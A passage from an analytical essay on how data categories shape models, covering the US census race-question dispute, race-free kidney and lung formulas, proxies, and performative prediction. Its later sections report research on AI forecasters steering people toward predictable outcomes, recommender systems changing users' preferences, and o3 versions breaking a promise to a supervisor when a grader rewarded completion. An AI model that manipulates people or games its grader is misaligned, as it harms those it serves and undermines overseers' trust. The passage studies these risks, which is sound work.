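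Even a good crosswalk may become inaccurate. When schools, clinics and employers all offer a Middle Eastern box, people who had never thought of themselves as Middle Eastern may begin to, through the looping effect. The probabilities from a 2015 test would then be wrong by 2030. Translating backwards is easier in principle, because the 1997 rules put MENA under White. But it doesn't reproduce the old answers either, as the 16 per cent who wrote their origin under "some other race" show.

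Revising a category can also distort statistical series that span the change. The American Community Survey (ACS), the Bureau's large annual sample survey, publishes estimates that pool five years of answers. If it switched questions in 2029, its 2027–2031 estimates would combine two years of answers to the old question with three years of answers to the new one. A town with 200 MENA residents in every year could appear to have 120.

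### The dispute over the American census

The 2024 standards gave the main federal agencies until 28 September 2025 to submit plans and until 28 March 2029 to make their forms comply. OMB (2025) moved the deadline for plans to 28 March 2026 and the deadline for forms to 28 September 2029. OMB (2026) then extended the deadline for plans by another year, to 28 March 2027, and did not change the other deadlines.

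The Census Bureau had planned to use the new question in the 2027 ACS and was still citing that plan in April 2026. But in a document dated 11 May it kept the 1997 standards, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). The Bureau cited the extra year for agency plans. The Task Force objected that the extension covered only the paperwork, and that waiting would leave too little time to learn from the survey before the 2030 census. The Task Force has the stronger argument on timing, because if the new question started in the 2028 survey, the first results might not appear until September 2029.

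In September 2026, the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race in the census, which has collected racial data since 1790. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) contains two independent proposals. One would exclude most foreigners without permanent residence from the count used to allocate seats in the House of Representatives. The other would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the census form.

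The Bureau's main reason is constitutional. It argues that the census exists to allocate seats, and that this count should be "colorblind" and free of questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". It also expects more people to respond to a shorter form, and thinks existing government records could replace some questions. The proposal would still allow questions about race in the ACS and other surveys.

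Some conservatives object to the categories themselves. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russell Vought, argued in May 2026 that racial targets and racially drawn voting districts depend on the government first sorting people into categories, and that finer categories encourage more of both. Its language is much more heated than Benthall and Haynes's, but its concern overlaps with their worry about using racial data.

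Governments use the census for much more than allocating House seats, which the Bureau rightly says does not require data on race. *Proposed Rule on the 2030 Census* (2026), an analysis by the National Association of Counties (NACo), says that census data help distribute $2.8 trillion a year across 353 federal programmes. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil-rights organisation, relies on census data to bring voting-rights cases and expects the rule to make Latinos less visible.

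The disagreement is largely about whether other sources could replace the census's racial data. Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional census official, says in Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) that racial data from the American Community Survey are not detailed enough to enforce voting and fair housing laws, and that the census is the benchmark for every other sample. The Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) makes a commercial case on behalf of market researchers. Both are interested parties, but the point about benchmarks is sound, because a survey that reaches too few young Black men can correct for this only if someone knows how many there are in the population.

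Civil-rights advocates fear that if the census used existing records, officials would again decide people's race for them, as enumerators once did. Contreras notes that the Bureau already combines sources to assign race when it works with administrative data, but that the proposal does not specify whether this would replace people's own answers in 2030. If it did, the census would inherit the race recorded by clerks or on earlier forms.

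The Bureau extended the deadline for comments from 13 October to 2 November and received nearly 150,000, most of them opposed, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). In the House, 153 Democrats wrote against the rule and 45 Republicans wrote in support. Because commenters are self-selected, the count is weak evidence of what most Americans think. In mid-November the rule was still a proposal. The administration is due to send Congress its list of question topics by 1 April 2027, and Congress has the final authority over the census. Lawsuits are likely, and a new president could reverse the plan in 2029.

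### Kidneys and lungs without race

Medicine has already removed race from some widely used formulas. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, a waste product that builds up when they filter badly. For a man with a creatinine level S above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the standard American equation from 2009 was

141 × (S/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

The last factor was there because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, better measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine. In 2021 researchers refitted the equation without race:

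142 × (S/0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

For a man of 50, the two equations give these estimates.

| Creatinine | 2009, recorded as Black | 2009, recorded as not Black | 2021, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 67 | 58 | 61 |
| 1.5 | 62 | 54 | 56 |
| 3.8 | 20.2 | 17.4 | 18.5 |

A patient whose estimated kidney function (eGFR) stays below 60 for three months counts as having chronic kidney disease. Under the new equation, a Black man with a creatinine of 1.5 gains the diagnosis, and a man who is not Black with a creatinine of 1.4 loses it. American patients can start to collect waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. Under the old equation, a man with a creatinine of 3.8 met that threshold if he was not Black but missed it if he was.

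An earlier diagnosis can give a patient specialist care and better treatment. It can also prevent the patient from donating a kidney to a relative, or lead a doctor to lower the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. Black patients gained access to transplants, and some other patients will now wait longer for a diagnosis.

The average difference found in the studies remained after race was removed from the equation. A single equation fitted to everyone tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in others, so the choice of equation depends partly on which errors do more damage. The old equation also made errors that don't show up in averages. For example, a man with one Black parent had an estimate of 62 or 54 depending on which box a receptionist ticked. When a decision is close, a doctor can avoid much of the problem by also measuring cystatin C, a blood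 protein for which the equations need no racial adjustment.

Hospitals could correct past decisions because they had kept the creatinine results. From January 2023, the American transplant network required them to look for Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and to credit the lost waiting time. Staff put the old measurements into the new formula, so they didn't need a crosswalk. If the files had recorded only "not yet eligible", nobody could have worked out which patients were owed waiting time, or how much.

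It is harder to say who gains from the change to lung tests. These tests measure how much air a patient can blow out and compare it with the normal volume for someone of that age, sex and height. Older reference tables also used race, and set a lower normal volume for Black patients. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended the same standard for all races. Suppose the normal volume had been 3.5 litres for a Black man and 4.2 for a White man of the same build, and is now 3.9 for both. A Black man who blows 3.0 litres drops from 86 to 77 per cent of normal, while a White man who blows 3.3 rises from 79 to 85. If a pension scheme pays for damage below 80 per cent, the Black man now qualifies and the White man no longer does. But if a fire brigade rejects applicants below 80 per cent, or a surgeon hesitates to operate on them, the Black man loses the job or may not get the operation.

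### What the other inputs still reveal

The kidney equation has so few inputs that deleting race removes its effect, and two men of the same age with the same creatinine now get the same estimate. Models trained on administrative records may have hundreds of inputs, some of them closely related to the deleted one, so deleting a category may not remove its effect.

In a hypothetical city, groups A and B are the same size. Nine-tenths of A live in the north and nine-tenths of B in the south. In the records, 20 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B have some outcome, wherever they live. A model with group and address as inputs predicts those rates and does not use the address. If the group is deleted and the model retrained, it uses the address instead, predicting 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 per cent for the north and 11 per cent for the south. The average prediction is then 18.2 per cent for A and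 11.8 per cent for B, so 6.4 points of the original 10-point gap remain. With language, school and employer as additional inputs, the model could recover most of the rest.

Deletion does change the predictions for individuals. A member of A who lives in the south drops from 20 to 11 per cent, and a member of B in the north rises from 10 to 19. Whether this is fairer depends on why the recorded rates differed. If investigators had simply watched group A more closely, the model now gives northerners higher predictions than southerners because of that scrutiny. The Oakland simulation had a similar result, although PredPol's algorithm used no racial data.

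Finding such a gap requires the deleted category. An office can keep race out of a model's inputs and hold it in a separate file for testing, but many lenders and employers have no such file. Auditors then often estimate each person's group from surname and address, using

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose 60 per cent of people who share a woman's surname belong to group A. One in 1,000 members of A lives in her neighbourhood, compared with one in 4,000 of everyone else. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the fraction of that group living in the neighbourhood gives 0.0006 for A and 0.0001 for everyone else, so the chance that she belongs to A is 6/7, or about 86 per cent. In the United States, the surname lists and the detailed neighbourhood counts both come from the census. If the 2030 form has no race question, an auditor testing a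 lender's model in 2035 may have to rely on neighbourhood counts from 2020.

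## When a model gains accuracy by changing people

Deleting a category or rewriting its codes changes the data available to a model, but developers usually still train the model for low error. They can lower that error by learning more about people or by influencing what people do. In the school example, the model with the lowest error exaggerated the gap between two groups of pupils. Ordinary retraining never produced that model, but other ways of training and choosing models might.

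Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have encountered the same problem in a proposal for using very capable AI safely. The proposal is to build an oracle, a system that only makes forecasts and does not pursue goals of its own. But people react to the forecasts they read, so rewarding an oracle for accuracy also rewards it for making the world more predictable, whether or not that makes the world better.

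### Three forecasts that all come true

Suppose an employment office publishes the chance, p, that a job-seeker in a certain town will still be out of work after a year. When the figure is low, employers invite people to interviews and caseworkers find them places on courses. When it is high, both tend to give up. The share of job-seekers who then stay unemployed is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.2)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.9)

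The forecast is self-fulfilling where the last term is zero, which happens at 20, 50 and 90 per cent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula of the same form for a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run while the paper's readers decide whether to withdraw their money.

A self-fulfilling forecast p is off by 1 − p for the people who stay unemployed and by p for everyone else. Its expected squared error is therefore

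p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

| Forecast | Share who stay unemployed | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

All three forecasts would pass a calibration check. A system that chose among them by accuracy would settle on the 90 per cent forecast. In a town with 1,000 job-seekers, 900 people would then be out of work instead of 200.

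Minimising squared error favours whichever outcome is closest to certain, not unemployment as such. If the self-fulfilling values were 10, 50 and 80 per cent, the errors would be 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, and the same system would end up at 10 per cent, the best outcome for the unemployed.

A calibrated forecast can also have a very high error, as when an influential school announces that every student has a 50 per cent chance of graduating. Perdomo calls such forecasts undesirable because of their high error, and treats steering outcomes as part of predicting well.

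In one of Perdomo's examples, the outcome is one percentage point away from whatever forecast is announced, so forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent are equally accurate. But if the outcome is the unemployment rate, announcing 0 leaves 1 per cent of people without work, while announcing 100 leaves 99 per cent.

### Scoring rules that normally reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. Squared error is proper. For example, someone who thinks the chance of rain is 70 per cent expects an error of 0.21 if they say so and 0.22 if they say 80 per cent. Neither forecast affects the weather, but job-seekers and employers may react to a forecast, and then the forecaster is no longer comparing two reports about the same chance.

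Oesterheld and colleagues show that switching to another proper rule does not remove the problem. They prove that for any rule under which only honest reporting is optimal, and any self-fulfilling value between 0 and 1, people could react in a way that makes some other forecast score better. This is true even if the reactions are weak enough to leave only one self-fulfilling value. Under fairly mild conditions, a self-fulfilling value between 0 and 1 almost never scores best when the pattern of reactions is drawn at random.

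As in the school example, exaggerating a forecast a little adds almost no error and can make the outcome more certain. In the town, the best-scoring forecast is 100 per cent. If the office publishes that, 94 per cent of job-seekers stay unemployed and the error is 0.06, lower than at any of the self-fulfilling values.

How far off can the best-scoring forecast be? Write L for the largest change in the outcome per unit of change in the forecast. For squared error and a yes-or-no outcome, the general bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove reduces to

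|p − R(p)| ≤ L × |p − 1/2|

If a ten-point change in the forecast never moves the outcome by more than two points, L is 0.2 and the forecast can be at most 10 points off. The school district reaches this limit exactly. Its officials follow the model with L = 0.25. The optimal model predicts 70 per cent for pupils with the autism code, which is off by 0.25 × 20 = 5 points.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 invented patterns of reaction to a forecast, each with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. Real reactions may be weaker or stronger, but errors of this size would matter to anyone planning around the forecast.

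When there are only two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct, for any limit on people's reactions, a proper rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. But this makes the stakes very uneven. The rule might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near a half. With three or more outcomes, such as finding work, staying unemployed and leaving the labour market, no proper rule can reduce the error below a certain size for every pattern of reaction within the limit.

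Even a rule that keeps forecasts nearly honest still favours either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling value. The office could favour the lowest by adding a penalty of 0.2 for each person who stays unemployed, which would make the average total 0.20 at 20 per cent and 0.27 at 90 per cent. The rule would still be proper, because the penalty does not depend on the forecast. But the best-scoring forecast would be about 5 per cent, and nearly 14 per cent of people would then stay unemployed. The office would get a much better outcome by publishing a false figure, but a job-seeker who planned her savings around that figure might run short of money.

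The office can avoid rewarding influence by using ordinary retraining, which treats the latest outcomes as fixed while it fits the next forecast. The town's forecasts then drift down to 20 per cent if the first one is 45 per cent, and up to 90 per cent if it is 55. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be safer, because the forecasts end up honest and the training does not select an outcome for its score. That seems right, but a town whose first model was trained on recession-year files could still end up at 90 per cent by accident.

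Some researchers have proposed changing how forecasters are scored. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome, in a model that includes audits. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters, so that each gains only what the others lose. A forecaster then gains no advantage by making the outcome easier to predict, provided its rivals can predict the new outcome equally well.

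### Incentives that a training method can hide

A system may never learn to steer people, even if steering would lower its error, because its training may not connect steering with the reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call this kind of incentive "hidden". They built small tests to find out which training methods reveal it.

In one test, a learner repeatedly forecasts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. If both normally have a variance of 1, forecasting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round and removes 1 from it in the next. A learner fails the test if it forecasts more than 0.5.

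Ordinary training, which adjusts the learner slightly after each error, passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the size of each adjustment. With this addition, the learners often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The measure of error had not changed, but a learner that happened to make the bad forecast could have a lower error afterwards, and the procedure copied the learners with the lowest error.

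A second test used a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so they expected it never to cooperate. Population-based training again often produced cooperation, and so did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, even without a population of learners. In three of the five runs shown, the learner cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperation tended to coincide with the higher rewards that earlier cooperation had produced. A developer therefore can't rule out long-term influence just by setting a system to count only immediate reward.

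Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and where readers left if the top article did not suit them. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved accuracy sooner than ordinary training. Readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. This extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, which suggests that weaker learners could not take advantage of changes in readers. Because the researchers built the influence into the site, the results are evidence about training methods, not about how easily news changes real readers.

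Their remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so when a learner makes the next round easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. This largely worked in the two small tests but failed on the news site. It would not help the employment office either. There the forecast changes the outcome used to score it, so the model benefits before anyone can swap it.

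### Systems that change what people want

If an office rewarded a system for satisfying people instead of forecasting what happens to them, people's wishes could still change, possibly under the system's influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by letting the reward for an action depend on the person's current state of mind.

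In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. His ratings total −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If developers train the system to maximise this total over three steps or more, its best strategy is to convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

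A shorter time horizon removes that incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets a click immediately but later makes readers trust the site less, so a system that counts only the next click will favour it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Developers might instead record Bob's wishes once and serve those. If he was already a believer at that point, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he later changed his mind. Asking him again may not help, because he may repeat the preference the system has maintained. An employment service that retrains on satisfaction surveys could have the same problem. If it gradually talks a woman who wanted to be a nurse into warehouse work, she may truthfully report that she is satisfied, and her answer would then count as evidence that the advice was good.

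Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what such a system should aim for and find that each either allows influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals permits only policies that every possible version of the person, influenced or not, would like at least as much as having the system do nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. Developers also can't simply forbid influence, because people go to a tutor or a therapist in order to change. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is one correct definition, but they point out that people help one another acceptably without one.

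### Which systems have the incentive

Training a model once on old files does not reward it for influencing people. When life2vec learned to predict deaths, for example, the people in its training files had already died or survived, and no prediction could change that. Such a model may still affect people once an office uses it, and its predictions may become more accurate as a result, but its training did not select for that effect.

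Retraining alone does not change this, because each round uses outcomes that have already happened. The incentive appears when someone compares models by their error in use. Suppose a ministry lets each region retrain its own unemployment forecast, and long-term unemployment settles at 20 per cent in the north and 90 per cent in the south. The northern model's error is 0.16 and the southern model's is 0.09, so a manager adopts the southern model everywhere. If people in the north react as people in the south did, long-term unemployment there will rise to 90 per cent.

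The numbers are extreme, but the manager has made an ordinary comparison and chosen the more accurate model. This is essentially population-based training with a manager doing the copying. The developers don't need to know that forecasts affect employers, and the models don't need to have goals.

Developers and customers already select AI agents in similar ways. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes how training carries rewarded instances of a model into the next round and drops the rest, and how customers give the next job to the instance that completed the last one. The customer may see only that the job is done, so if an agent finished sooner by persuading people to ask for less, rehiring it would also reward the persuasion.

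*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a simple version of this. In a small artificial model, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it tended to accompany high-reward actions and rarer when it accompanied low-reward ones. It could not spread if none of the available actions displayed it. By the same logic, a forecasting system's predictions would have to influence people at least occasionally before selection could favour that influence.

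Reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward, raises the problem more directly. If an action influences a person and the reward then goes up, training reinforces both the action and the influence. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four games with loopholes, including one based on proxy metrics. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

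*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence of what such training can do. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training, to test how far each version's behaviour depended on what it had learned about the grader, the automated program that scores a model's output during training.

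They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and finishing a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
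|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew over the run, while results for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. Comparing two opposite sets of documents makes it unlikely that the models were just copying whatever the documents mentioned. But the trend comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the extra training may have changed the models in other ways.

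*Physics of RL* suggests why this might become more common. In its toy model, more varied reinforcement learning environments make reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about the reward helps in all of them, while a habit learned for one task may be useless for another.

This evidence bears only indirectly on models trained on administrative records. The grader in the o3 study is a program, and scoring well on it did not require changing anyone the model was making predictions about. The systems that produced Wisconsin's dropout warnings and Rotterdam's fraud scores had not learned by acting and receiving rewards. The o3 results are therefore not evidence that such models try to make their predictions come true.

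The results matter more for an office that replaces its scoring model with a language-model agent. Suppose the agent both forecasts job-seekers' chances and advises them, and its developers use reinforcement learning to reward accurate forecasts. The agent could then raise its reward by discouraging clients whose chances look poor. The o3 study gives reason to take that possibility seriously, though it does not show how often an agent would find this strategy or how well it would work on real people.

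An office can remove some of the incentive to gain accuracy by changing people, even without knowing what its model has learned. It can choose between versions by testing them on people whom neither version has influenced, such as the random unscored groups that would also help to measure feedback loops. A model's test score then doesn't improve when its own predictions make outcomes easier to predict. This works best when predictions affect people one at a time. If employers across a town have read the same forecast, leaving some job-seekers unscored will not protect them from it, so the office would need to compare whole towns.
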